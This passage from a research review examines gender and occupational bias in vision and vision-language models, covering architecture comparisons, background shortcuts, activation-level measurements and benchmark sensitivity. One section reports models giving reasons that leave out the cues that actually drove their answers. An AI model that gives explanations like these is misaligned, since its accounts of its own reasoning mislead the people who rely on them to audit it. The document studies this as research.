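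The scores followed stereotypes, with CEOs and engineers closer to men, and nurses and teachers closer to women. The team added up the absolute values of the four scores and repeated the test with the faces in the job photographs blacked out.

| Faces | Training | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Balanced | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Visible | Skewed | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Blacked out | Balanced | 0.79 | 0.44 |
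| Blacked out | Skewed | 0.60 | 0.74 |

With faces visible, the transformers had higher totals after both kinds of training. But the two columns may not share a scale, because one model's features can be more spread out than another's, which makes all of its differences larger. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) uses a related score that divides the difference by the standard deviation, which makes models easier to compare.

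Comparing each type of model with itself across the two kinds of training avoids part of this problem. With faces visible, the convolutional total was 2.2 times as high after skewed training as after balanced training, and the transformer total was 1.7 times as high. The skewed photographs had a proportionally larger effect on the convolutional networks.

### Testing the global-attention explanation

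Mandal and colleagues suggest that global attention lets transformers infer gender from more parts of the picture. Blacking out the faces partly tests this, because clothing, posture and the room remain visible. Transformers should have scored higher than the convolutional networks if they were better at using those cues. They did after skewed training, but after balanced training the convolutional networks scored 0.79 and the transformers 0.44.

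The convolutional results are odd in another way. Hiding the faces almost quadrupled the networks' total after balanced training. With faces hidden, the total was also lower after skewed training than after balanced training, although skewed training should strengthen the association. Mandal and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but say they are not sure. Convolutions may amplify fine detail and so perform badly without the smoother information in a face, or the networks may fail to settle on another part of the picture. Chance may also have affected the results, because each run used only five job photographs of each gender.

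Receptive fields don't explain the accuracy results well either. The team suggests that ResNet-152 lost the most accuracy among the convolutional networks because its receptive field is larger. But Xception lost the least accuracy of all eight models, even though, by the rule given earlier, its final features can draw on a region more than 1,000 pixels wide, about five times VGG16's 212.

They also suggest that larger patches capture more global information and so increase bias. The transformers with 32-pixel patches did lose more accuracy than those with 16-pixel patches. However, attention covers the whole image at either patch size, and larger patches only divide it more coarsely.

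None of these tests varied the background. Photographs of nurses and CEOs differ in clothing, posture and setting, so even a real difference between architectures could not be attributed to the scene without showing the same people against different backgrounds.

In a final test, the team compared two convolutional and two transformer versions of CLIP. They gave each version pictures of men and women, with 100 occupations to choose from, and measured what share of its answers for each gender went to the three most common answers. For women, the top three accounted for an average of 52.5% of the convolutional versions' answers and 58.5% of the transformer versions'. For men, the averages were 46.5% and 47.5%. This measures how concentrated the answers were, not whether they fit a stereotype. "Housekeeper" and "beautician" were common answers for women, but one transformer version's top three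 for men included "hairdresser".

### Transformers and misleading backgrounds

Ghosal and colleagues used three datasets with spurious correlations built in. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In their version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, models had to recognise grey hair, and about 80% of the grey-haired people in the training data were men. In ColorMNIST, handwritten zeros and ones usually appeared on particular background colours.

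They compared transformers with BiT, a family of convolutional networks based on ResNet. Some models were first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has 12.8 million images by their count, and others on the usual ImageNet, which has 1.3 million. The scores below are worst-group accuracies, in per cent.

| Test | First training | Model size | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.8 million images | Large | 89.3 | 80.5 |
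| Waterbirds | 12.8 million images | Small | 85.5 | 75.1 |
| CelebA | 12.8 million images | Large | 94.1 | 89.8 |
| CelebA | 12.8 million images | Small | 91.5 | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds | 1.3 million images | Large | 44.6 | 60.3 |
| Waterbirds | 1.3 million images | Small | 46.7 | 63.5 |

The transformers did better than the convolutional networks after the larger pretraining and worse after the smaller one. Model size does not explain their lead, because the small models had similar numbers of parameters (22 and 24 million) and the large transformer had fewer than half as many as the large convolutional network.

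The gap between transformers and convolutional networks was narrower when the team swapped backgrounds. They measured how often a model's correct answer stayed the same when a bird's background changed between water and land. After the larger pre-training, the large transformer scored 93.9% and the large convolutional network 92.9%. The small models differed more, with 93.3% for the transformer and 88.9% for the convolutional network. In the ColorMNIST version of the test, which randomly changed the colours of the digit and its background, the best transformer's answers never changed.

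To explain the transformers' lead, Ghosal and colleagues examined the attention weights in their best model. Patches across the image gave most weight to the bird's beak, claws and plumage, even when a water bird stood on land. The team then restricted each patch to attending only to its neighbours at test time. Worst-group accuracy fell as the restriction tightened, and at the tightest setting the model misclassified every bird in the smallest group. They concluded that global attention protects against spurious correlations. But they had trained the model with unrestricted attention, so the restriction might have disrupted its calculations in ways unrelated to backgrounds.

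Another of their experiments suggests that transformers learn more from exceptions. When the team removed 90% of the water birds on land from the training data, the small convolutional network's performance fell almost to the level of random guessing. The small transformer's performance fell less.

### How far the two findings conflict

Mandal and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when the training photographs became skewed. Their cues were on the person as well as in the scene. Ghosal and colleagues kept the skew fixed and measured accuracy on the photographs that didn't fit it.

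Differences in pretraining might also reconcile the conflicting results. Mandal and colleagues do not specify which version of ImageNet they used to pretrain their models. If it was the smaller one, their transformers' poor results would fit the reversal in the last two rows of the table. This would still not explain the low accuracy after balanced training or the unequal fine-tuning.

The explanations are harder to reconcile, because global attention is a cause of bias in one and a protection against it in the other. Attention gives a transformer access to both the bird's beak and the pond behind it, but training determines which one the model uses, which would be compatible with either result.

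Two members of the second team, Ghosal and Li (2023), later published a journal version under the same title. They dropped the abstract's claim that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks and left out the restricted-attention test. They emphasised model size and the amount of pretraining instead, and added newer architectures. After the larger pretraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.5% for Swin and 82.5% for DeiT-III, both transformers, and 76.7% for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. After the smaller pretraining, ConvNeXt (66.1%) scored above Swin (61.7%) but below DeiT-III (69.6%).

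Ghosal and Li also froze the original features and trained only a final classifier. The best transformer and the best convolutional network then tied at 68.3%, so the transformer's earlier lead did not come from its original features alone.

Fine-tuning choices could matter more than architecture. When Ghosal and Li used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, the worst-group accuracy of one small convolutional network fell from 75.1% to 40.8%. RandAugment, which randomly edits the images, raised it to 78.7%. The 34-point fall is about twice the largest gap between architectures in the table above.

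### Matched comparisons

A fair comparison of transformers and convolutional networks would use models of similar size, trained on the same data and tuned with equal care. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues made the first rigorously controlled comparison of this kind in 2021. When they trained a convolutional network with the transformer's recipe, the two models were equally resistant to images altered to fool them. The transformer still did better on corrupted, unusual and repainted photographs, but those tests don't isolate the effect of the background.

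Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, ran a closer test of background reliance. They compared eight models with 20 to 30 million parameters, all first trained on the smaller ImageNet. They searched the same range of training settings for each model and averaged the results over 16 runs. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Convolutional network | Accuracy (%) | Transformer | Accuracy (%) |
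|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.4 | Hiera-T | 43.6 |
| BiT-S | 42.4 | ViT-S | 43.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.7 | DeiT-III-S | 51.5 |
| ConvNeXt V2-T | 51.9 | Swin-T | 52.1 |

The best convolutional network and the best transformer performed about equally well, as they did on CelebA, where ConvNeXt V2-T reached 44.8% and Swin-T 44.6%. The choice of models could change which type appears better, since Swin-T beats ResNet-50 by 18 points but ConvNeXt V2-T beats ViT-S by 8. Mandal and colleagues compared early transformers with even older convolutional networks.

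Zhang and colleagues criticise Ghosal and Li for comparing models that were pretrained differently. They also report that better tuning raised one small transformer's score by 4.7 points. Their own models were also pretrained with different recipes, which may partly explain the advantage of newer designs. They did not test pretraining on larger datasets, where Ghosal and colleagues found that transformers outperformed convolutional networks.

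The type of shortcut also matters. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a small white square, whose position depended on the class, to images from four simple datasets. When they removed the square at test time, transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. Transformers receive position information with every patch, whereas a convolutional filter responds to the square in the same way wherever it appears. The result may therefore be weak evidence about shortcuts such as a kitchen or an office, which can appear anywhere in the picture.

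Some researchers have stopped ranking architectures. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) covers ResNet, ConvNeXt, two kinds of transformer and two families of models pretrained at large scale. It tests whether a cue's precision predicts how much models within each family rely on that cue.

The closest comparison for occupations used photographs cropped to the face, so background scenes can't have caused any difference it found between transformers and convolutional networks. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) measured how closely four versions of CLIP matched the 220 photographs to phrases about work. They divided each model's average gender difference by the difference that random groups of faces would produce. The ratios were 2.00 and 1.95 for the transformers,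 and 1.85 and 1.84 for the convolutional networks. The gap is small and may not be real, because the paper's statistics contain errors, including averages that fall outside their own confidence intervals.

Ghate and colleagues tested 131 CLIP models for links between social groups and pleasant or unpleasant concepts. The choice of training data predicted the strength of these links, while the type of architecture had no statistically significant effect. Only 17 of the models had convolutional image encoders, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between convolutional networks and transformers. It also did not test occupations.

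## Measurements inside vision-language models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can study what happens between the photograph and the answer, instead of comparing only the answers. They do this by running the model and recording its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) recorded activations for pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. They found that models often answered "male" even when their activations were closer to female words than to male ones.

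### Guessing the gender of faceless workers

The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured people at work. A human annotator checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender. The final set covered 15 occupations, usually with 60 pictures each, and showed each worker in a setting that suited the job.

The measurements cover four open models with seven or eight billion parameters: two versions of Qwen, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL2.5. When the prompt asked what the person was doing, the Qwen models and InternVL almost always gave neutral descriptions. LLaVA described 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of cleaners as male, although the prompt did not mention gender.

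A second prompt asked for a one-word guess, male or female. The table gives the percentage of "male" guesses for nine of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women's share of US jobs (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-v1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Cleaner | 86.4 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
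| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The models guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although women hold 92% of those jobs. No model guessed "female" for most of the pictures of any job held mainly by men. LLaVA's answers also depended heavily on the prompt. In its free descriptions, it called 27% of the hairdressers female and 8% male, but it guessed "male" for 97% of them when the prompt required a choice.

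Nobody can score these guesses for accuracy, because the figures have no true gender. The prompt also named "male" before "female", so a tendency to pick the first option may explain part of the default to "male". Asking the question in both orders would test this.

Alternatively, the generator may have drawn bodies that looked male. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that Gemini's 2.5 Flash image model overwhelmingly draws women when given neutral prompts such as "a human being". A general tendency to draw male bodies is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the generator may behave differently when a prompt names a job.

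### A male default with stereotypes on top

The models defaulted to "male" even for scenes such as a salon or a flower shop, which counts against the idea that scenes simply trigger stereotypes. But the occupation still made a difference. Across the four models, "female" made up about 35% of the guesses for the seven occupations in which women hold more than 70% of the jobs, and about 5% for the five in which they hold less than 30%.

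A strong default combined with a weaker stereotype would produce this pattern. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "male", and salons appear three times as often in pictures of women as in pictures of men. A salon in the background reduces the odds to 3 to 1, but the model still answers "male". A test that records only the answer would miss this change in the odds.

### A gender score for each patch

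To look for such hidden effects, Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed a score that they call LALS, for Latent Association Leaning Score. In these models, the patches of an image pass through the same layers as the words of the prompt. The score compares each patch with gendered words at a chosen layer:

1. The researchers list equal numbers of female words, such as "mother" and "actress", and male words, such as "father" and "actor". They record the model's own numerical representation of each word.
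2. They convert the activations for a patch into the same space as the words, using an existing method called LatentLens.
3. They find the 20 entries closest to the patch and count how many are female and how many are male.

patch score = (female entries − male entries) ÷ 20

If 14 of the 20 nearest entries are female and 6 are male, the patch scores +0.4. A score of +1 means all 20 are female, and −1 means all are male. The score for a whole image is the average over the 5% of patches that lean most strongly in either direction.

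The score worked as intended in several checks. When the team added a man to a picture of a kitchen, a cluster of male-leaning patches appeared on him, and adding a woman produced a female-leaning cluster. Randomly reassigning the words' gender labels removed 98% of the signal.

The team also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It identified visible gender with 97% accuracy at layer 4. On the ambiguous pictures, its predictions correlated only moderately with LALS (0.52). The team had trained the probe on people whose gender was visible, and the ambiguous pictures lacked the cues it used.

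### Female associations peak and then fade

Pictures of firefighters and construction workers had a male association from the early layers to the last. Pictures of nurses and makeup artists had a female association that peaked about 70% to 80% of the way through the network and persisted to the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, a female association also built up in the middle layers, but it then collapsed and sometimes became male.

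Cleaners were an exception, where the models did not match the labour statistics. Women hold 86% of cleaning jobs, but the models' internal representations of the pictures leaned male, and the models guessed "male".

Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret the fade as suppression of the female signal before the model answers. The fade appeared in all four models, though in LLaVA the scores fell towards zero without becoming male. It was milder in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so this training seems to have strengthened an existing pattern.

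The team also gave Qwen2-VL the names of occupations without pictures. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female association grew towards the final layers. They conclude that the collapse is specific to images.

The fade could have a cause other than suppression. Attention copies information from the image patches to the positions where the model writes its answer, and the patches may matter less afterward. A falling score on the patches would then show that the information had moved. But this explanation would also have to account for why the male signal did not fade.

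Real photographs gave similar results, although the sample was small. The team compared ten photographs with ten generated pictures for each of two jobs. Across layers, the scores for the photographs and the generated pictures had a correlation of 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses. The nurse correlation was not statistically significant, and the "nurse" photographs included doctors.

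### The figure and the room

Scenes alone did not produce a clear gender association. Ten pictures of scenes without people had an average score of +0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.005. An empty kitchen and an empty construction site both scored close to zero, although kitchens are stereotypically associated with women and construction sites with men.

Clothing had a much larger effect. The team changed the colour of one item of clothing in pictures of construction workers and nurses, keeping the pose and scene the same. A pink hat roughly halved the construction workers' male score. Pink scrubs more than doubled the nurses' female score compared with blue scrubs.

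These results suggest that the gender signal comes more from the person than from the room. But ten pictures are a small sample, and a net score of zero can result from male-leaning and female-leaning patches cancelling out. The heatmap of the empty kitchen was nearly flat, which makes cancellation unlikely for that picture. In pictures with a person, the score uses only the strongest 5% of patches, so it could miss a weak association spread across the room.

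A picture of an empty room also cannot show how the room affects the model's treatment of someone standing in it. The pictures of different occupations varied in clothing, tools and setting together, and the study did not place the same faceless figure in both a salon and a garage. Swapping the backgrounds this way and measuring the score on the figure's patches would test the background's effect directly.

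The study's preliminary search experiment had the same problem. For each ambiguous picture, the team found the most similar pictures in a small gallery of men and women. About 70% to 80% of the closest matches for florists and preschool teachers were women, compared with almost none for construction workers. But the women in the gallery were indoors in service settings and the men were outdoors doing physical work, so the matches may have reflected the scenes.

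### What a heatmap can locate

A heatmap of these scores shows which patches are close to gendered words at a particular layer, but it cannot show where the information in those patches came from, because attention has already mixed information from across the image.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much the background changes a model's activations for an object. They showed LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 each object in its original scene and on plain grey, then compared the activations for the patches covering the object. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL, both well below 1, so removing the background changed the object's activations even though its pixels stayed the same.

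The object's patches also carried information about the missing scene. With only one object visible, LLaVA chose the correct scene from eight options 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many of the wrong answers were plausible places for the object. When Vilas and colleagues accepted any scene in which the object occurred in their dataset, both models scored about 85%.

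A female-leaning patch on a nurse's scrubs could therefore contain information from the hospital ward around her. The scrubs could also suggest a ward when none is visible. Vilas and colleagues tested objects found in homes and landscapes, so the size of the effect in images of people is unknown. The plain grey background may also have changed the activations just because it looked unusual. Blurring the background has a similar problem, since the blur itself can change a model's bias score.

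### Testing cause by changing activations

Heatmaps and probes measure correlation. A probe may predict gender from a layer's activations with 97% accuracy even if the model never uses that information to answer. To test for a causal effect, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether the answer changes.

In the first of two methods, Marin-Llobet and colleagues calculated a gender direction, the difference between the average representations of female and male words, and removed it from the image patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. They used 20 pictures for each occupation.

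| Occupation | "Female" guesses before removal (%) | After removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65 | 30 |
| Preschool teacher | 60 | 40 |
| Librarian | 50 | 40 |
| Pilot | 45 | 30 |
| Firefighter | 0 | 0 |

The change for nurses amounts to seven pictures and the change for librarians to two, so the figure for each occupation is uncertain. The overall fall suggests that the model used some of the gender information in its middle layers.

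They then added a female direction, calculated from pictures of men and women, to the middle layers. For three occupations that usually received "male" guesses, Qwen2-VL's average share of "female" guesses rose from about 22% to 100%. Adding a random direction of the same size had little effect. The result shows that adding a large enough female direction can control the answer, but it does not measure how much gender information contributes without the intervention. The experiments also did not identify which parts of the late layers reduce the female signal.

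Activation replacement uses activations from one run of a model in another run of the same model. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* describes tests of eight models on photographs from FACET and COCO. The researchers first asked about the person's labelled gender, for example "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", and saved the activations at one layer. They then asked about a male nurse in the same photograph, blended the saved activations into the same layer during this second run, and measured how the model's preference for "yes" over "no" changed.

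layer's contribution = change caused by the replacement ÷ change caused by swapping the gender word

If changing "female" to "male" lowers the score for "yes" by 1 point, and replacing one layer's activations restores 0.6 points, that layer's contribution is 60%. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model on FACET, the contribution rose from 33% at the first language layer to 65% at the last.

The figures for LLaVA's image layers, 34% to 35%, are harder to interpret. LLaVA encodes the image before combining it with the question, so changing a word in the question should not change the image layers' activations, and replacing those activations should have no effect. Part of the measured contribution may therefore come from the procedure, and the same fault could raise the figures for the language layers. In the smaller InstructBLIP model, the image layers contributed almost nothing on this test, as expected.

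Replacing activations can also exaggerate a layer's ordinary role. When the researchers estimated the indirect effect without replacing them, it was close to zero. They conclude that their method finds where a replacement can change the answer, which may differ from where the bias arises.

The method also did not reliably predict where a repair would work. When the team weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 one at a time, the changes in a bias score had a correlation of only 0.33 with the layers' measured effects. Weakening the layer with the second-largest measured effect changed the bias score by 0.003, compared with 0.182 for the last language layer. Weakening the image layers also produced large changes, but possibly because the model could no longer process images properly. Attempts to reduce bias by suppressing internal features therefore need their own tests of bias and accuracy.

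These replacements all came from changing a word in the question, so they do not test the effect of a room. To test that, researchers could take two photographs of the same woman, one in an office and one in a nursery, and copy the activations for the office background into the model's run on the nursery photograph. If the model's job label changed to the one it gave for the office photograph, the copied activations would have caused the change. Repeating the test with the activations for the patches that cover the woman would show whether information about the room had spread to them.

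### What models leave out of their reasons

Asking a model to explain its answer is easier than changing its activations, and it also works with closed models. But the explanation may omit the cue that influenced the answer.

In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) asked five open models to choose a job for each of 420 cropped faces and give a reason. The crops showed almost no background, and the 32 options included "homemaker" and "criminal". The models chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, especially Indian women, and "business owner" and "criminal" more often for men. Asking for reasons reduced some of these differences but did not remove the overall pattern.

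One Qwen model gave "smiling" as its reason both for labelling a man an engineer and for labelling a woman a homemaker, so the smile cannot explain why the labels differed. Desai and colleagues suggest that the model produces such explanations after the choice, to justify it, and that it may have used visual cues it did not mention. The example does not prove that gender was the missing cue, because the two photographs showed different people. A test would need to change only the person's apparent gender.

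Some explanations included a setting that the crop did not show. A Gemma model chose "farmer" for a man in a turban, with the explanation that his appearance suggested a rural or agricultural setting. The setting in an explanation may therefore come from a stereotype about the person, much as one commercial service returned "kitchen" for portraits of congresswomen.

Models' explanations may also cite some cues more readily than others. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested open models as well as OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5. On Waterbirds, every model's explanations cited the background as a basis for the answer at significant rates. On CelebA, which asked whether a celebrity was blond, no model's explanations cited gender as a basis, although many mentioned it and the models' accuracy depended on it. Balasubramanian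 and colleagues suggest that models more often name a cue that seems reasonable to use. If so, a model identifying a woman's occupation could cite the hospital corridor behind her and leave out her gender, even if it used both.

A model can mention a cue without resisting it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to reason about one of the faceless florists. The model wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the occupation is not gender-specific, and then guessed "male".

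Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, counted how often models mentioned cues that misled them. They asked Qwen2.5-VL for the colour of a polygon in pictures with added marks that pointed to a wrong answer. The model chose that answer in 44 of 50 cases and did not mention the marks in 40 of those explanations. When the team also added a misleading written hint, the model chose the wrong answer in 49 cases, but only six explanations mentioned neither cue.

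Most of the added disclosure was about the written hint. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 had explanations that mentioned only the written hint, and just eight had explanations that mentioned the marks in the picture. These marks were deliberate hints, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary room behind a person, but they do show that an explanation can mention one influence and omit another.

### Tests of larger and newer models

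The models in these internal studies are small and open, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers generally cannot inspect the activations of the leading commercial models, so they compare the models' answers instead. This way they can establish that an edit changed a decision, but not where in the network the change occurred.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues included exploratory runs of three smaller commercial models from 2026. GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues in 19 of 22 image-comparison questions and mentioned them in none of those 19 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned a cue in all 20. The tasks differed, so the results cannot be used to rank the models, and none of the tasks concerned occupations.

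*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used 48 photographs of people in six occupations and made ten versions of each, changing the race and gender of the face while keeping the clothes and background. The models favoured the male versions when asked who appeared to earn more, and the female versions when asked who seemed safer to approach. They also estimated lower salaries for the versions showing most non-white groups than for the white versions. Differences in the scene cannot explain these gaps, because the scene was the same in all versions of a photograph.

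Chen and colleagues also compared these answers from Gemini with those it gave for an earlier collection of ordinary photographs, in which clothes and backgrounds varied. For salary, the measure of how far each gender's answers departed from the overall pattern was 1.8 to 2.5 times as large on the ordinary photographs. Clothes and scenes may have added to the effect of the face, but the two collections also showed different people.

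The setting and clothes in a picture can affect which job candidate newer models choose. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on pairs of pictures. An image editor changed how synthetic candidates were presented, and the models chose the edited versions more often. The successful edits commonly added formal business clothes and a professional setting. Cherep and colleagues did not separate the effect of the setting from that of the clothes, or test whether the same edits helped women and men equally.

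## How backgrounds distort tests for gender bias

Most tests for gender bias use ordinary photographs. A researcher asks a model the same question, such as whether the person would suit teaching, about pictures of men and women, and counts any difference in the answers as bias. That inference fails if the men and women appear in different settings.

Suppose a model answers "yes" for 60% of people in classrooms and 20% of people in workshops, whatever their gender. If 70% of the women's pictures and 30% of the men's show classrooms, the model answers "yes" for 48% of the women and 32% of the men. The test shows a 16-point gap, although the model treats men and women in the same room identically. Scenes can also hide bias. If the model's "yes" rate for men were 16 points higher in every room and its rates for women stayed the same, both groups would score 48% and the test would show no gap.

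Using equal numbers of men and women, as in the test sets for *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, would not help here because the percentages are already calculated separately for each gender.

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, demonstrated the problem with a search method that had no information about gender. They replaced gendered words in COCO captions with neutral ones, then ranked the captions by how many words they shared with a query. Their bias score, MaxSkew, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the over-represented gender's share of the top results and its expected share, so 0 means no skew. On a gender-balanced set, with 25 results per query, this method scored 0.25 and CLIP 0.24. Both scores correspond to one gender making up about 64% of the results. A random ranking scored 0.14, or about 58%, because 25 randomly chosen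 results will always include more of one gender.

### Gender cues in four benchmarks

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues checked four datasets that researchers use to test vision-language models. COCO-gender adds gender labels to COCO photographs, MIAP to OpenImages, and PHASE to Conceptual Captions. The fourth, FACET, also has occupation labels.

The team trained classifiers to predict the gender label from one kind of information at a time. They balanced the genders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

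| Benchmark | Women / men pictured | Colour (%) | Lighting (%) | Objects (%) | Background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 1,568 / 3,156 | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 7,009 / 21,776 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 1,459 / 4,501 | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| PHASE | 4,031 / 6,831 | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

The background classifier received each photograph with the person's region blacked out. The black region still shows the person's size and position, as in the earlier masking tests on COCO and OpenImages, so scenery accounts for only part of these scores. With an older network as the classifier, the background scores ranged from 55.5% to 63.5%.

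### A gap in "yes" answers

Hirota and colleagues then asked whether these cues change the measured bias. They put 81 questions to six open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The questions covered 20 personality traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The score, YGap, is:

YGap = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women

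A positive score means more "yes" answers for men. The published scores combine all the questions, so a model that linked women to nursing as strongly as it linked men to engineering could score zero.

The team edited the photographs and recalculated the score. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10% to 30% of the objects, or blurred everything except the person. People shown 200 of the most heavily edited pictures agreed with the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time, so the edits had not hidden the person's apparent gender. The sensitivity to each edit, written Δ, is:

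Δ = 100 × |original score − score after the edit| ÷ |original score|

Even weak blurring changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO-gender by 166%. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the same model's score by an average of 20.1%, while most changes in brightness changed the models' scores by less than 10%.

*Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* reports the scores themselves, which make the percentages look less dramatic. The gaps below are in percentage points.

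| Model and benchmark | Original gap | Gap after weak blur | Change | Δ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 166 |
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175 |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | +0.65 | +1.32 | 0.67 | 104 |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | +3.82 | +4.92 | 1.10 | 29 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO-gender | −3.69 | −3.88 | 0.19 | 6 |

Qwen2-VL's gap changed more on PHASE than on FACET, but its Δ on PHASE was less than a third as large because the original gap there was bigger. Δ divides the change by the original gap, so a change from 0.010 to 0.027 counts as 170%, while an equal change from 0.100 to 0.117 counts as 17%. The team left out original gaps below 0.005 for this reason, but gaps just above that limit still produce very large percentages.

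The change in LLaVA-OneVision's answers is probably not random noise, since the two stronger blurs gave similar gaps of −3.22 and −3.12. But how often the model answers "yes" changed by only about two points.

Small gaps also make rankings unreliable. When researchers blacked out objects in FACET images, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of five models to the second most biased. But before the edit, three of the five had gaps between 0.65 and 0.72 points, so their order meant little.

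### Blurring did not reduce CLIP's skew

The team also tested five CLIP-style models by searching gender-balanced image sets for phrases such as "a photo of a doctor" and measuring MaxSkew over the top 1,000 images. Weak blurring changed the score by up to 43%, and strong blurring by up to 51%.

The direction of these changes matters more than their size. Blurring the background raised the skew in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, benchmark and blur strength, while blacking out objects lowered it in 59 of 60. If sharp backgrounds had been inflating the measured bias, blurring should have lowered it. Blurring may instead have left CLIP with less of the scene to match to the word "doctor", so that the person's appearance counted for more. The drop after masking objects suggests that objects contribute to the skew, although some masks also covered part of the person.

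### What the derivation assumes

Hirota and colleagues support their reading of Δ with a short derivation. The share of a given answer for one gender is an average over backgrounds:

p(o | g) = ∫ p(o | g, b) p(b | g) db

Here o is the answer, g the gender and b the background. The teaching example has only two backgrounds, so the women's 48% is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3.

Suppose an edit changes the backgrounds of individual pictures without regard to gender but keeps the overall mix of backgrounds the same. The gap would stay the same if men and women already appeared in the same places, because each gender would keep the same mix. If they appeared in different places, the edit would weaken the link between gender and place, and the gap could change. A large Δ would then indicate that the original gap came partly from the backgrounds.

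Blurring changes the mix of backgrounds by replacing sharp classrooms and workshops with blurred ones, which were rare in the original set. A model might react to blur differently in pictures of men than in pictures of women, which would change the gap even if both had appeared in the same settings. Δ therefore measures how sensitive the score is to blurring, but not how much of the score came from men and women appearing in different settings.

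Shuffling the backgrounds among all the photographs would fit the assumption better. The classrooms and workshops would stay the same, but each would be equally likely to appear behind a man or a woman. In the teaching example, with equal numbers of each gender, men and women would both score 40% and the false gap would disappear. The test would also need control swaps that replace each background with another of the same type, as in the bird experiment.

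Some evidence supports the broader claim that cues linked to gender distort the scores. Editing cues that predicted gender better tended to produce larger changes, with a correlation of 0.31 for the models that answer questions and 0.54 for the CLIP-style models. These correlations are modest, and the edits were not equally severe, since blacking out a third of the objects changes an image more than a slight shift in hue does.

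### The case for reporting sensitivity

Hirota and colleagues argue that nobody can build a benchmark free of such cues. Researchers cannot label every colour and background detail, and removing everything linked to gender would also remove useful evidence. Image generators could produce matched pictures, but they are biased too. The team therefore recommends publishing Δ with each bias score, so that readers can tell a model with little bias from one that only scores well on a particular set of photographs.

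In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%, but the arithmetic does not support this. A 10% change puts the first model's gap between 0.045 and 0.055, while a 50% change puts the second's between 0.015 and 0.045. The second model's gap is less stable, but it never exceeds the first's.

They also suggest a combined score:

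β = bias × (1 + αΔ)

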